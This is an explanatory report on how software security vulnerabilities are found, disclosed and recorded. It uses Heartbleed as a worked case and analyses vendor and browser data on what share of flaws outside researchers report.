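# Security vulnerabilities found by outside researchers and attackers

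## What a security vulnerability is and how one is found, reported and recorded

A security vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone break a security rule the system should enforce. The rule may be that only the owner of a mailbox can read it, or that a visitor to a website cannot run programs on the server behind it. Companies and volunteer projects test their software for such flaws before release, but many remain and are found later. The person who finds one may work for the vendor, the company or project that makes and maintains the product. An outside researcher looks for vulnerabilities and reports them, paid or unpaid, without working for the vendor. An attacker finds or uses a vulnerability to break into systems without permission.

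A bug is any behaviour the programmers did not intend. It becomes a vulnerability when someone can use it to cross a boundary, for instance to read another person's data or take over a machine. Most bugs, such as a calendar showing the wrong week, are not vulnerabilities. Much depends on where the code runs. A program that crashes on a damaged file is a nuisance on a laptop, but on a public server that accepts files from anyone, the same crash lets a stranger shut down the service. In practice, people draw the line differently. The Linux project, whose kernel is the core of Android phones and most servers, began issuing public vulnerability identifiers for its own code in February 2024. It then issued them for thousands of bug fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a running dataset. The kernel developers reason that almost any bug that deep in a system might turn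 out to be usable.

An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using a vulnerability. A researcher may find that a program mishandles memory but never work out how to break in through that fault, and a flaw can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it. A proof of concept is an exploit written as a demonstration, and a vulnerability is "exploited in the wild" when attackers use it against real targets.

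### The life of one flaw

Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, went through every stage that later sections refer to, and its dates are unusually well documented. The flaw was in OpenSSL, free software that a large part of the web used to encrypt connections. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature that let one computer check that another was still connected. The first computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the second sent the same message back. The code did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive the byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret encryption key. eWeek's *Heartbleed Saga Continues* gives the same limit of 64 kilobytes per request, but an attacker could keep sending requests.

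Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, recounts that a German graduate student volunteering for OpenSSL made the Heartbleed mistake in 2011, and that a British consultant approved the change. The project released the code in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012, with the heartbeat feature on by default. Thousands of large companies then used it for two years. Schneier complains that none of them reviewed it, although the mistake looks obvious in hindsight.

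Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw CVE-2014-0160 on or before 21 March 2014 and reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. Google patched its own servers in the meantime. On the morning of 3 April, researchers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing company, found the same flaw while adding features to their test tools. *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Eronen, 2014), a message written on behalf of Finland's national cybersecurity centre, NCSC-FI, gives the timing. Codenomicon found the flaw at about 09:30 Finnish time and told only NCSC-FI, at about 14:30.

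The second discovery came less than two days after Google's report, although the flaw had been in users' hands for more than two years. Several readers commenting on *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed* (bennyboy64, 2014), a summary of a newspaper's reconstruction, suggested a leak, but none produced evidence for it. Eronen's message gives a more ordinary explanation, that a company which builds tools for testing this kind of software found the flaw during such testing. Security researchers call this kind of repeat discovery "rediscovery".

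Before the flaw was made public, NCSC-FI spent a few hours reproducing it and a couple of days writing a technical report, and then contacted OpenSSL. Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, warned four other makers of operating systems in the early hours of 7 April. Three more projects replied to an email that contained few details, but they got nothing further because the Red Hat employee in India who was sending the details had gone to bed. By the time he woke, NCSC-FI's report had reached OpenSSL. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, had learned of the flaw early and had already patched it. OpenSSL published its advisory and a corrected version that same day, which is when most of the world learned of the flaw.

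Publishing a vulnerability along with its fix lets users protect themselves, but it also shows attackers where to look, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Servers remain vulnerable until their administrators install the update. In a 2026 case, an AI research agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

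### Disclosure and bug bounties

Mehta and Codenomicon's approach is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and both publish at about the same time, so that users learn of the danger when they can do something about it. Finders commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, because a vendor may otherwise delay acting on the report. If the finder does not know whom to contact, or many vendors share the same code, a national centre such as NCSC-FI can pass on the report. Deciding whom to tell early is difficult because each company told can protect its users sooner but may also leak the information.

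A finder does not have to take this route. Some researchers publish at once because they believe users deserve to know, and others sell their findings to brokers or governments. Vendors compete with those buyers partly through bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outside researchers for valid vulnerability reports. The vendor states which products are open to testing and what it will pay, typically more for more serious flaws. A researcher sends in the steps that reproduce the problem, the vendor's staff check them, and the first person to report a valid flaw is paid. Firms such as HackerOne handle incoming reports for many vendors.

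Private reports take their recipients a good deal of work to handle, and one well-known project has begun to limit them. Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *100.000 CVEs* that the private channel is now only for the two highest severity grades. The maintainer Daniel Stenberg attributed the change to a wave of reports, many from researchers using AI tools. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the "high" grade, and Stenberg hopes that more people will help assess and fix such reports if they are public.

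### Identifiers, scores and the list of exploited flaws

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities is called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The non-profit organisation MITRE launched it in 1999 with money from the US government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that defends civilian government networks, oversees it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. Each entry, called a CVE record, gives one disclosed vulnerability an identifier made of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. Researchers, IT departments and scanning tools can then use the same identifier for the same flaw.

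More than 460 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, may assign identifiers to vulnerabilities. The authority for a flaw is typically the product's vendor, and Microsoft, Apple, Google, Linux and OpenSSL all number their own flaws. Otherwise, it is often a security research organisation. An authority of last resort handles flaws outside every other authority's scope. An organisation can request an identifier before a flaw is public, as NCSC-FI did in April 2014 when it asked an American coordination centre for a number for "a critical issue in OpenSSL" and gave no details. Since a vendor often writes the record of its own flaw, the organisation named as the assigner is not necessarily the one that found it.

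The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard for rating the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and how much the attack harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A flaw that any stranger can use over the internet to take full control scores near the top, while one that requires an administrator's password scores much lower.

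| CVSS score | Severity |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | None |
| 0.1–3.9 | Low |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium |
| 7.0–8.9 | High |
| 9.0–10.0 | Critical |

Counts of "high-severity" flaws may not be comparable, because not everyone uses these bands. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of September 22, 2025* (2025) labels every score of 7.0 or above "high", and Google's analysts use their own rating, which does not follow CVSS. The score also reflects only what an attacker could do with a flaw, not whether any attacker is doing it. Of the 17,223 CVE records that Epoch AI counted for November 2026, 7,995 were high or critical, so an IT department that treated all of those as emergencies could not decide which to fix first.

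CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws for which there is evidence of real attacks, a small minority of all those published. CISA created it in 2021, along with an order requiring federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) announced a replacement for that order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases deadlines on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the vulnerable machine faces the public internet, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control a successful attack would give. Agencies have three days to fix flaws with the worst combinations of these factors and must also check whether an intruder has already got in, while the lowest-risk flaws can in some cases wait for a system's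 next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

### Zero-days and n-days

Victims can prevent some attacks by updating their software, but not others. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited in the wild before a patch was public. An n-day, such as the one the BeyondTrust attackers used, is a vulnerability that is already public and fixed but that attackers can still exploit on systems whose owners have not updated.

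Journalists, including Greig (2026) in *Google*, often define a zero-day slightly differently, as a flaw exploited before the vendor knows of it. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ for a flaw like Heartbleed. If an attacker had exploited it on 4 April 2014, when OpenSSL had known of the flaw for three days but no fix was available, Heartbleed would have been a zero-day by Google's definition but not by the journalists'. Later sections use Google's definition, which suits this report better because it depends on what users could do to protect themselves. It is hard to determine whether anyone did exploit Heartbleed before 7 April, because ordinary server logs did not record heartbeat requests.

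### The present scale

The number of vulnerabilities published each month more than doubled between January and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Epoch AI's series rises from 4,275 in January to 12,252 in August, 14,922 in September, 17,001 in October and 17,223 in November. The two series probably filter or date records differently.

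The number of CVE records for 2026 has exceeded forecasts. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) projected 65,632 records for the year from data up to the end of April, about 50% more than an earlier industry forecast. CISA's September paper on the catalogue put the total above 67,000 by 18 September, and *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) cites a projection of 96,000 by the end of the year. The count passed that figure in mid-November. According to Cornelißen, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records by 13 November and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 109,348 by 5 December.

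These figures count published records, so they do not show that programmers wrote worse code in 2026. A record published in October may describe a ten-year-old mistake. Part of the rise comes from record-keeping. In the spring, jgamblin warned that the forecast depended on two organisations continuing to publish records at an unusual rate, one of them working through a backlog. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thought searching with AI tools accounted for most of what the company was seeing.

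Neither Mehta nor the researchers at Codenomicon worked for OpenSSL, and within about two weeks of each other they found a mistake that the project's own developers had missed for more than two years. The first questions are how typical this is and who finds the serious flaws in software after its release. The harder question is whether vendors could find these flaws first, or whether some flaws in any complex system will come to light only after release, when adversaries go looking for them.

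## What it means to say a flaw was found after release or by an outsider

Arguments about who finds vulnerabilities tend to merge two questions, when a flaw was found and who found it. A flaw can be found before or after the vendor releases the affected version, and the finder can be the vendor's staff, an outside researcher (paid or unpaid for the report), or an attacker. The questions are easy to confuse in a case like Heartbleed, which outsiders found after release. But a vendor's staff also find flaws in products that customers have used for years, and outsiders sometimes find flaws before any customer has the product. In 2022 the chipmaker Intel twice recruited outside researchers to attack TDX, a feature meant to protect a cloud customer's data from the company running the cloud. According to Intel's *2022 Product Security Report* (2023), they worked on a private cloud inside Intel's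 data centres before the feature went on sale.

A flaw found after release got past the vendor's testing, no matter who found it. But an outsider's report shows only that the outsider found the flaw first, and the vendor's staff might have found it a month later.

### Three fractions

| Fraction | Counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| After-release fraction | Flaws that nobody found until the affected version was in users' hands | All flaws that anyone has found |
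| Outside share | Published flaws that someone other than the vendor first reported or used | All published flaws in a named set |
| Attacker-first fraction | Exploited flaws that attackers found before the vendor or any researcher did | All flaws exploited in the wild |

Suppose people eventually find 1,000 flaws in a product. The vendor removes 900 of them before release. Of the other 100, the vendor's staff later find 55, outside researchers find 40 and attackers find 5. The after-release fraction is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. If the vendor publishes all 100, the outside share is 45%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of its flaws before customers see them, even though outsiders find nearly half of the flaws that reach customers.

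Now suppose the vendor fixes 30 of its own 55 finds in ordinary updates without disclosing them. Outsiders then account for 45 of the 70 published flaws, so their share rises to 64%, even though nobody has found anything new and the product is as safe as before.

Suppose attackers also exploit 15 of the other published flaws, after the fixes come out, against customers who have not updated. Attackers have then exploited 20 flaws and were first to 5 of them, so the attacker-first fraction is 25%. Those 5 flaws are 7% of the published ones and 0.5% of all 1,000.

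The fractions can also change independently. If the vendor improves its testing so that it removes 950 flaws before release, and the remaining 50 divide among finders in the same proportions as before, the after-release fraction halves while the outside share stays at 45%. If the vendor instead dismisses the staff who examine released products, and nobody else finds their 55 flaws, the outside share rises to 100% although outsiders have found no more than before. The outside share is therefore a poor guide to how well the vendor tested before release, because it depends on who is looking afterward and on what the vendor publishes.

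All three fractions leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, whose number researchers can only estimate. Investigators seldom know when an attacker found a flaw, so for the attacker-first fraction they count zero-days instead. That count includes flaws that a researcher had already reported and the vendor was still repairing, and it misses any attack that nobody noticed.

### What public records leave out

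Public data cannot show what fraction of flaws are found after release, because flaws that vendors fix before release normally get no CVE record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the organisations that assign identifiers should not assign one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, which cover software built around the Erlang programming language, are stricter about new versions of existing products. They require the flaw to be in publicly released software, which excludes development branches. In the example above, the 900 flaws would appear only in the vendor's private records. Intel says most potential vulnerabilities are found and fixed during development, but its published tallies do not include them.

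Vendors have a good deal of discretion over whether to publish flaws in their released products. The CVE Program recommends that an authority publish a flaw and assign it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people other than the vendor need to act on it or assess the risk. Publication is otherwise optional, and even the recommendation is worded as a "should", while the same document uses "must" for binding duties. An authority may not assign an identifier to a flaw that it intends to keep private, unless someone else has disclosed it or is expected to. A vendor that quietly fixes a minor flaw its own staff found is therefore following the rules. It has less control over a flaw found by an outsider, who can publish it. So silent fixing mostly keeps the vendor's own finds out of the record, which raises the share found by outsiders, as in the example.

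The record is even thinner for cloud services. The provider corrects the code on its own servers and customers have nothing to install, so one of the two recommended grounds for publishing usually doesn't apply. Under the rules, an authority may not refuse a number merely because the product runs in the cloud, and there is a special tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. But a provider that finds and fixes a flaw the same afternoon has little reason to create a record. Many flaws can go unrecorded as a result. Intel's *2023 Product Security Report* (2024) describes a 16-day event at which 88 invited hackers attacked one of Intel's online services and sent in 428 reports, which came down to 75 separate vulnerabilities.

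Even when a CVE record exists, it may not show who found the flaw. The rules forbid naming finders in the description, and the separate credits field is optional. In the mailing-list thread *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, Greg KH (2026) attributed the gaps in CVE records to almost all the fields being optional. He was replying to a message about GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects. GitHub collects the names of people who report flaws and shows them on its advisory pages, but leaves them out of the two standard formats in which analysts download vulnerability data.

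The credits that do appear are free text. GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits*, a page of a public vulnerability database, lists 180 different credit entries that contain the word "internal". GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, uses the same full sentence as the credit on 98 advisories. Two entries for the security company Palo Alto Networks differ only by a final full stop. Another entry thanks "our internal security research teams" without naming the company. To separate staff from outsiders, an analyst has to match names to employers by hand or write a program that guesses.

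How an analyst treats flaws with no credited finder can determine the share attributed to outsiders. Counting them all as found by the vendor lowers that share, while excluding them raises it if vendors credit outsiders by name but rarely credit their own staff.

Even a complete credit may name only the first person to report a flaw, who is not always the first to find it. lmodel's *Enum*, a technical description of the CVE format, lists separate roles for a "finder", who identifies the vulnerability, and a "reporter", who notifies the vendor. Mehta knew of Heartbleed for at least eleven days before he reported it. If Codenomicon had found it on 25 March and written to OpenSSL at once, the public record might have credited only Codenomicon. An attacker who found it in 2013 and kept quiet would not appear in the record at all. Sometimes an outsider reports a flaw that the vendor has already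 found and put on its internal list of bugs but not made public.

### Intel's 93%

Intel publishes enough detail to show how much the definitions matter. Of the 243 vulnerabilities it fixed and published in 2022, its own employees found 137, or 56%. Outside researchers reported 90 through the bug bounty programme, and the other 16 came from elsewhere, including open-source projects that Intel manages and organisations that cannot or do not want to take bounties. The outside share was therefore 106, or 44%.

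Intel led its press release with a different number, saying that 93% of the 243 vulnerabilities "directly resulted" from its "proactive investments" in security. That figure combines the 90 bounty reports with the 137 finds by employees. In its report for the following year, Intel explicitly defined proactive work to include both searching internally and paying outsiders to search.

There is a reasonable case for counting this way, because Intel chose to spend the money and a paid report reaches the company before the flaw becomes public. The 93% figure is the relevant one for a customer who wants to know whether flaws arrive through a channel that Intel set up, but it doesn't show whether Intel's staff could have found the flaws alone.

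| Year | Intel staff | Bounty reports | Other outside reports | Total | Outside share | Share Intel calls proactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 144 | 70 | 22 | 236 | 39% | 91% |
| 2020 | 109 | 105 | 17 | 231 | 53% | 92% |
| 2021 | 113 | 97 | 16 | 226 | 50% | 93% |
| 2022 | 137 | 90 | 16 | 243 | 44% | 93% |

Between 2019 and 2020, the number of flaws found by Intel's staff fell by 35, and the number reported by bounty hunters rose by 35. The share found by outsiders rose by 14 percentage points, but the "proactive" total, which counts both groups, was 214 in both years.

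The company-wide share also averages over very different products. In 2022 outsiders reported 36 of the 54 flaws in Intel's software, but only 5 of the 62 in its networking products. Anyone can download a utility program and take it apart, while testing networking firmware takes equipment and knowledge that fewer people have. If Intel sold more software and everything else stayed the same, the share of its flaws reported by outsiders would go up.

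Outsiders reported an estimated 55% of Intel's 353 vulnerabilities in 2023, give or take seven points for rounding. The estimate is derived from two of Intel's figures. Intel called 94% of the vulnerabilities proactive, which leaves 6% that outsiders reported without a bounty, and it stated that 11% of the flaws reported by outsiders earned no bounty. The 6% of all vulnerabilities is therefore 11% of the outside reports. The bounty programme had grown from 68 researchers in 2019 to 265, and Intel attributes a tripling of its published software flaws in a single year to this growth.

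The most recent company-wide figures here are for 2024. Bryant's *2024 Intel Product Security Report Released*, written for Intel, states that 96% of the 374 vulnerabilities "were discovered through Intel's proactive product security assurance efforts" and that 53% earned a bounty. Subtracting the 53% from the 96% leaves at most 43% for Intel's staff, so outsiders reported at least 57%. The 96% may be too high. Arghire's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* gives proactive shares of 94% for the 81 firmware flaws and 92% for the 272 software flaws, and reports that Intel's staff found all 21 hardware flaws, which makes the overall proactive share 93%. With either figure, the proactive share was higher in 2024 than in 2019, while the share found by Intel's own employees had fallen from 61% to about 40%.

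Intel (2026) gives newer figures, for 2023 to 2025, on root-of-trust firmware, which checks that a machine's startup code is genuine, and confidential-computing firmware, which protects data even from the machine's operator.

| Firmware, 2023–2025 | Staff finds | Outside finds | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust, Intel | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Root of trust, AMD | 72 | 13 | 15% |
| Confidential computing, Intel | 26 | 5 | 16% |
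| Confidential computing, AMD | 36 | 19 | 35% |

Intel chose the categories and sorted AMD's advisories into them, and it has an obvious interest in the result because AMD is its main competitor in processors. Intel concedes that AMD's security processor handles many tasks that Intel's does not, which would give it more code that could contain flaws. Intel also cites a ranking by the firm ABI Research that puts it first among chipmakers. It calls that study independent in the 2026 report, but discloses in a footnote in the report for 2023 that it commissioned the study.

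A large number of published flaws can come from bad code or from a diligent search, and comparing counts does not show which. In 2023, AMD's staff found 69% of the published flaws in AMD's secure-startup firmware, while Intel's staff found 53% of those in Intel's. AMD did better by that measure, but Intel emphasised that AMD had more than three and a half times as many flaws.

AMD's record also contains a real case of the silent fixes in the 1,000-flaw example. Intel's *2021 Product Security Report* counts 58 processor and graphics flaws that AMD published between May and December 2021, none of which Intel could attribute to AMD's own researchers. AMD's outside share was apparently 100%. According to Intel, AMD did not start disclosing internal finds until May 2022. By 2024 the outside share was 42% by Intel's count, as relayed in Windows Central's *Intel's bold security claims*. The two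 counts may cover somewhat different products, but the change in disclosure policy would have produced a large drop even if AMD's engineers had worked exactly as before.

None of these numbers gives the fraction of Intel's flaws that were found after release. The company's incident team documents flaws that affect "production products", according to Intel's *Vulnerability Handling Guidelines*. The closest thing to evidence is a claim in the 2026 report that "security escapes", flaws missed in development that reach a finished product, are down 80% for products developed since 2019. Intel does not give a count. Newer products have also been on sale for less time, so people have had fewer years to find their flaws.

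### Contractors, rival teams, brokers and shared code

Some finders are hard to class as either vendor or outsider. Intel hires security firms every year to examine products under development. These firms averaged 57 finds per assessment in 2019, then 11, 9 and 8 in the next three years. The testers are not on Intel's payroll, but Intel picks them, sets the task and pays them whether or not they find a flaw. It makes sense to count their finds as the vendor's, because the question is what a vendor can catch with the testing it organises. Vendors also pay bounty hunters, but only when they find a flaw, and bounty hunters decide where to look, so they count as outsiders.

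Google's Project Zero is a team of researchers who look for serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, whoever makes it. Under the definition used here, a flaw they report in Apple's Safari browser counts as found by an outsider, but one they report in Chrome counts as found by the vendor, because Google makes Chrome. In March 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD's processors check updates to their internal code. It counts as an outside find because the researchers don't work for AMD.

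Whether a Project Zero report on Chrome should count as an internal or external finding depends on the question. Google employs the team, so the report is evidence that a vendor can find its own flaws by employing enough skilled people. But the team did not build Chrome and approaches it much as an outsider would, so the report can reasonably count as external when the question is whether a product needs scrutiny from people who did not write it. The published share of browser flaws found by outsiders changes with how these reports are classified, so anyone publishing a count should state how they classified them.

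A flaw that a researcher sells to a government agency is harder to count, because the sale usually depends on the vendor not learning of it. It qualifies as found after release by an outsider from the day of discovery, but no public count includes it. If the agency uses it to break into someone's phone and investigators catch the attack, the flaw becomes a zero-day and counts as attacker-first, since the agency used it without the phone owner's permission. That holds even if the agency acted lawfully in its own country. If the vendor's staff find the same flaw before any attack is caught, the vendor gets the credit and the earlier discovery stays secret. The outside share of published flaws therefore understates what outsiders know, and the records don't show by how much.

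When products share code, it can be hard to decide who the vendor is. Mehta was an outsider to OpenSSL's developers, but to Google he was an employee who had found a flaw in software running on the company's own servers. Under the CVE rules, products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier. A vendor that finds a flaw in someone else's library must notify the library's maintainers and, if they assign identifiers themselves, let them assign one first. Under the same principle, a finder is an outsider if they do not work for whoever maintains the flawed code.

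Vendors do not always follow that principle in their statistics. In 2021 Intel listed 37 flaws in graphics products as externally found, but 23 of them were in AMD components that Intel had shipped in one of its platforms. Leaving those out lowers the share of Intel's reported flaws found by outsiders that year from 50% to 44%. AMD had assigned identifiers to 22 of the 23 and published them in its own advisory, so adding the two companies' totals would count those 22 flaws twice.

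## How many published vulnerabilities outsiders report

The best measurements of the share of vulnerabilities reported by outsiders come from two web browsers, because their makers publicly list security reports from their own staff as well as from outsiders. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers reports for Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of the code in Google Chrome, from September 2008 to September 2022, and for Mozilla's Firefox from January 2012 to September 2022. Outsiders submitted 12,221 of the 25,358 valid Chromium reports (48%) and 1,837 of the 6,066 valid Firefox reports (30%).

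### Sorting the browser reports

For Chromium, the researchers counted a report as internal if it came from a Google or Chromium email address, or from Google's automated testing tool ClusterFuzz, unless a label marked it as external. An address doesn't always show whether the reporter works for Google. One apparent member of Chrome's security team filed reports from a Gmail account, while a former member with a chromium.org address kept reporting flaws and collecting rewards after leaving Google. Google also re-files outsiders' private reports, mostly through ClusterFuzz. To find the original reporters, the researchers searched the comments for phrases such as "credits to" next to the name of someone copied in on the report. They identified the outside reporter's address for 98% of the valid external reports.

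Firefox reports carry tags for outside reporters and for bounties, but the tags are incomplete. The researchers read the comments and found that about 650 reports that seemed to come from Mozilla's staff were from outsiders. Relying on the tags alone would have put the outside share of Firefox reports near 20% instead of 30%. The researchers also checked by hand about 50 people who seemed to have filed both staff and outside reports, and compared reporters' names with those in Mozilla's security advisories. They estimated that the final sorting was 97% accurate.

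These totals count reports, and several reports can describe one flaw. Both projects link each duplicate to the report it repeats, and the researchers followed these links back to the originals. They found 3,905 duplicates for Chromium and 1,262 for Firefox. The study does not give the outside share of the originals alone, but the counts limit its range. For Chromium's 21,453 originals, the share is between 39%, if outsiders filed every duplicate, and 57%, if staff did. For Firefox's 4,804 originals, it is between 12% and 38%. The true shares are probably well inside these ranges, since both staff and outsiders can file duplicates.

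Outsiders filed between 36% and 53% of Chromium reports in each year from 2009 to 2019, then 56% in 2020 and 60% in 2021. Internal reports fell from 1,908 in 2019 to 1,130 in 2021, while external reports rose from 1,241 to 1,665. Outsiders filed between 23% and 35% of Firefox reports in every full year.

### Before and after release

Chromium and Firefox both offer development versions, which testers and outside researchers can use before the stable version goes to ordinary users. Reports of flaws that exist only in development versions are therefore rare evidence of how much a vendor catches before release. Of the 13,477 Chromium reports that Atefi and colleagues could assign to one kind of version, 5,325 (40%) concerned development versions only. For Firefox, the figure was 3,064 of 6,066 (51%).

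Neither percentage measures exactly how much testing catches. Mistakes that developers correct before anyone files a security report aren't counted, so the real fraction caught early is higher. Firefox's percentage also has an error in the other direction. The researchers counted a flaw as affecting a stable version if Mozilla had listed it in a public advisory, and counted all others as affecting development versions. Those other flaws took 103 days to fix on average, which is longer than the interval between Firefox releases, so some of them probably reached ordinary users.

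The vendors' own staff and tools report most of the flaws found in development versions. Among Chromium reports, 79% of the external ones concerned stable versions, compared with 50% of the internal ones. Together with the total numbers of external and internal reports, those percentages imply that outsiders filed about 47% of the reports on stable versions but only about 19% of those on development versions. For Firefox, the corresponding shares are 35% and 25%. The 35% figure is the better estimate of the share of Firefox's published flaws that outsiders reported, because it covers the flaws in Mozilla's advisories.

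Outsiders might find some flaws before release instead of after it, because anyone can download a development version. Few search these versions, at least for Chromium, where 1,297 different outsiders reported flaws in stable versions and 198 in development versions. Atefi and colleagues recommend that vendors give outsiders more incentive to examine development versions.

It is harder to establish whether testing removes the easy flaws first. The researchers judged how hard a flaw was to find by whether someone else rediscovered it, reasoning that a second person is more likely to come across an easy one.

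| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that a second person reported | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Different outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days from first report to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

In Chromium, more than six times as many outsiders reported flaws in stable versions as in development versions, and they had more than six times as long to rediscover a flaw before it was fixed. Yet the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. In Firefox, stable versions had more outside reporters but a lower rediscovery rate, though flaws in them were also fixed sooner. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable versions are harder to find because development testing has already removed many of the easy ones. The inference is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't account for the hours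 outsiders spent searching or include the staff who do most of the searching in development versions.

Rediscoveries also cluster soon after a flaw's first report. For each day after that report, the researchers calculated what fraction of the still-unfixed flaws someone else reported that day. The fraction fell steeply within the first few days and then continued at a low level for a long time. Their explanation is that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while the others may stay hidden for years.

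Even stable versions show a small early peak. One possible cause is that outside researchers hold back flaws they find in development versions to earn more once the code reaches ordinary users, but neither vendor's reward rules paid more for flaws in stable versions. Another, which the study's researchers did not test, is that people tend to find flaws soon after the faulty code first appears. Whatever the cause, the study's researchers take the peak as a sign that development testing misses some flaws that are fairly easy to find. The rates are minimums, since an attacker who finds an already reported flaw does not file a duplicate.

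### What staff, outsiders and attackers find

In the browser data, outsiders appear to find a somewhat different mix of flaws from staff, so a vendor might not be able to replace them by hiring more people of the sort it already employs. The most common type among Chromium's internal reports (32.5%) was a memory-bounds error, in which a program reads or writes beyond the block of memory it should be using, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed. Among the external reports, the most common type was the use of memory that the program had already released. In Firefox, memory-bounds errors were the most common type in both groups, but staff most often reported flaws in the compiler that turns a web page's JavaScript into machine code, while outsiders most often reported flaws in the code that represents the page's structure.

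Outsiders also filed more of the reports rated critical, the highest severity, in both browsers. Reports from staff and outsiders differed by more than chance would explain in severity, type, component and programming language, even when the researchers looked only at stable versions. The overlap is still large. Blink, the part of Chromium that draws web pages, was the most common component for both groups, and memory-bounds errors were the most common type for both groups in stable versions.

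There is much less evidence on attackers. Atefi and colleagues started with CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, then searched the browser reports for phrases such as "exploited in the wild". They found 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. These can include n-days, flaws that were already public when exploited, so attackers did not necessarily find each one first.

The exploited flaws were more serious than the ones outsiders reported. In Chromium, 71% of exploited flaws were high severity, compared with 45% of external reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were critical, compared with 26%. All of the exploited Chromium flaws and 89% of the Firefox ones affected stable versions, as expected, since attackers gain little from a flaw that ordinary users do not have.

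The researchers suggest that bounties should steer people towards the kinds of flaws attackers exploit. Their data support this for severity, but much less for the underlying programming mistakes. Exploited flaws did not differ detectably in type from all the others, and there were too few of them to test against outsiders' reports alone. Memory-bounds errors were the most common type among exploited flaws and were also common in outsiders' reports. The clearest mismatch was in XPConnect, the part of Firefox that connects JavaScript to the browser's internal code. It had the most exploited flaws of any component, yet outsiders rarely reported flaws there.

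### What other vendors publish

Red Hat records how its security team first heard of each flaw it fixes. Its products contain much software that other projects maintain. Of the 1,012 vulnerabilities it fixed in the 12 months to 30 August 2014, its employees had found 17%. The team learned of the others from national response centres, reports by customers and researchers, the projects that maintain the software, other operating system makers, and public mailing lists and web pages. It used the public list of CVE identifiers to catch any that these sources missed.

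The remaining 83% includes flaws that a project's own developers found and reported to Red Hat, so it is not an outside share in the same sense as the browser figures. It measures how much a company that packages other people's software depends on others to find the flaws. Red Hat also acknowledges that a vendor can influence the number by investing in its own search or by copying other vendors' fixes.

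Cisco, which makes network equipment, reports the opposite balance. Cisco's *A Culture of Transparency*, from about autumn 2013, reports that the company found more than 60% of its published flaws internally. *Customers Deserve Transparency to Manage Risk*, a later, undated Cisco post, puts the internal share at two out of three flaws in the company's security advisories. The outside share was therefore between a third and 40%. Fortinet, which sells network security products, wrote in May 2024 that it had identified nearly 80% of its vulnerabilities internally in 2023. That implies an outside share of about 20%, but the figure covers flaws "discovered" in the year, so it may include some that Fortinet never published.

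In August 2015, Oracle's security chief, Mary Ann Davidson, wrote in a post that Oracle found 87% of security vulnerabilities itself, researchers found about 3% and customers found the rest. She did not say which set of vulnerabilities she was counting, so the percentages are hard to interpret. Oracle soon deleted the post and told Fortune (2015) that the text did not reflect the company's beliefs or its relationship with its customers.

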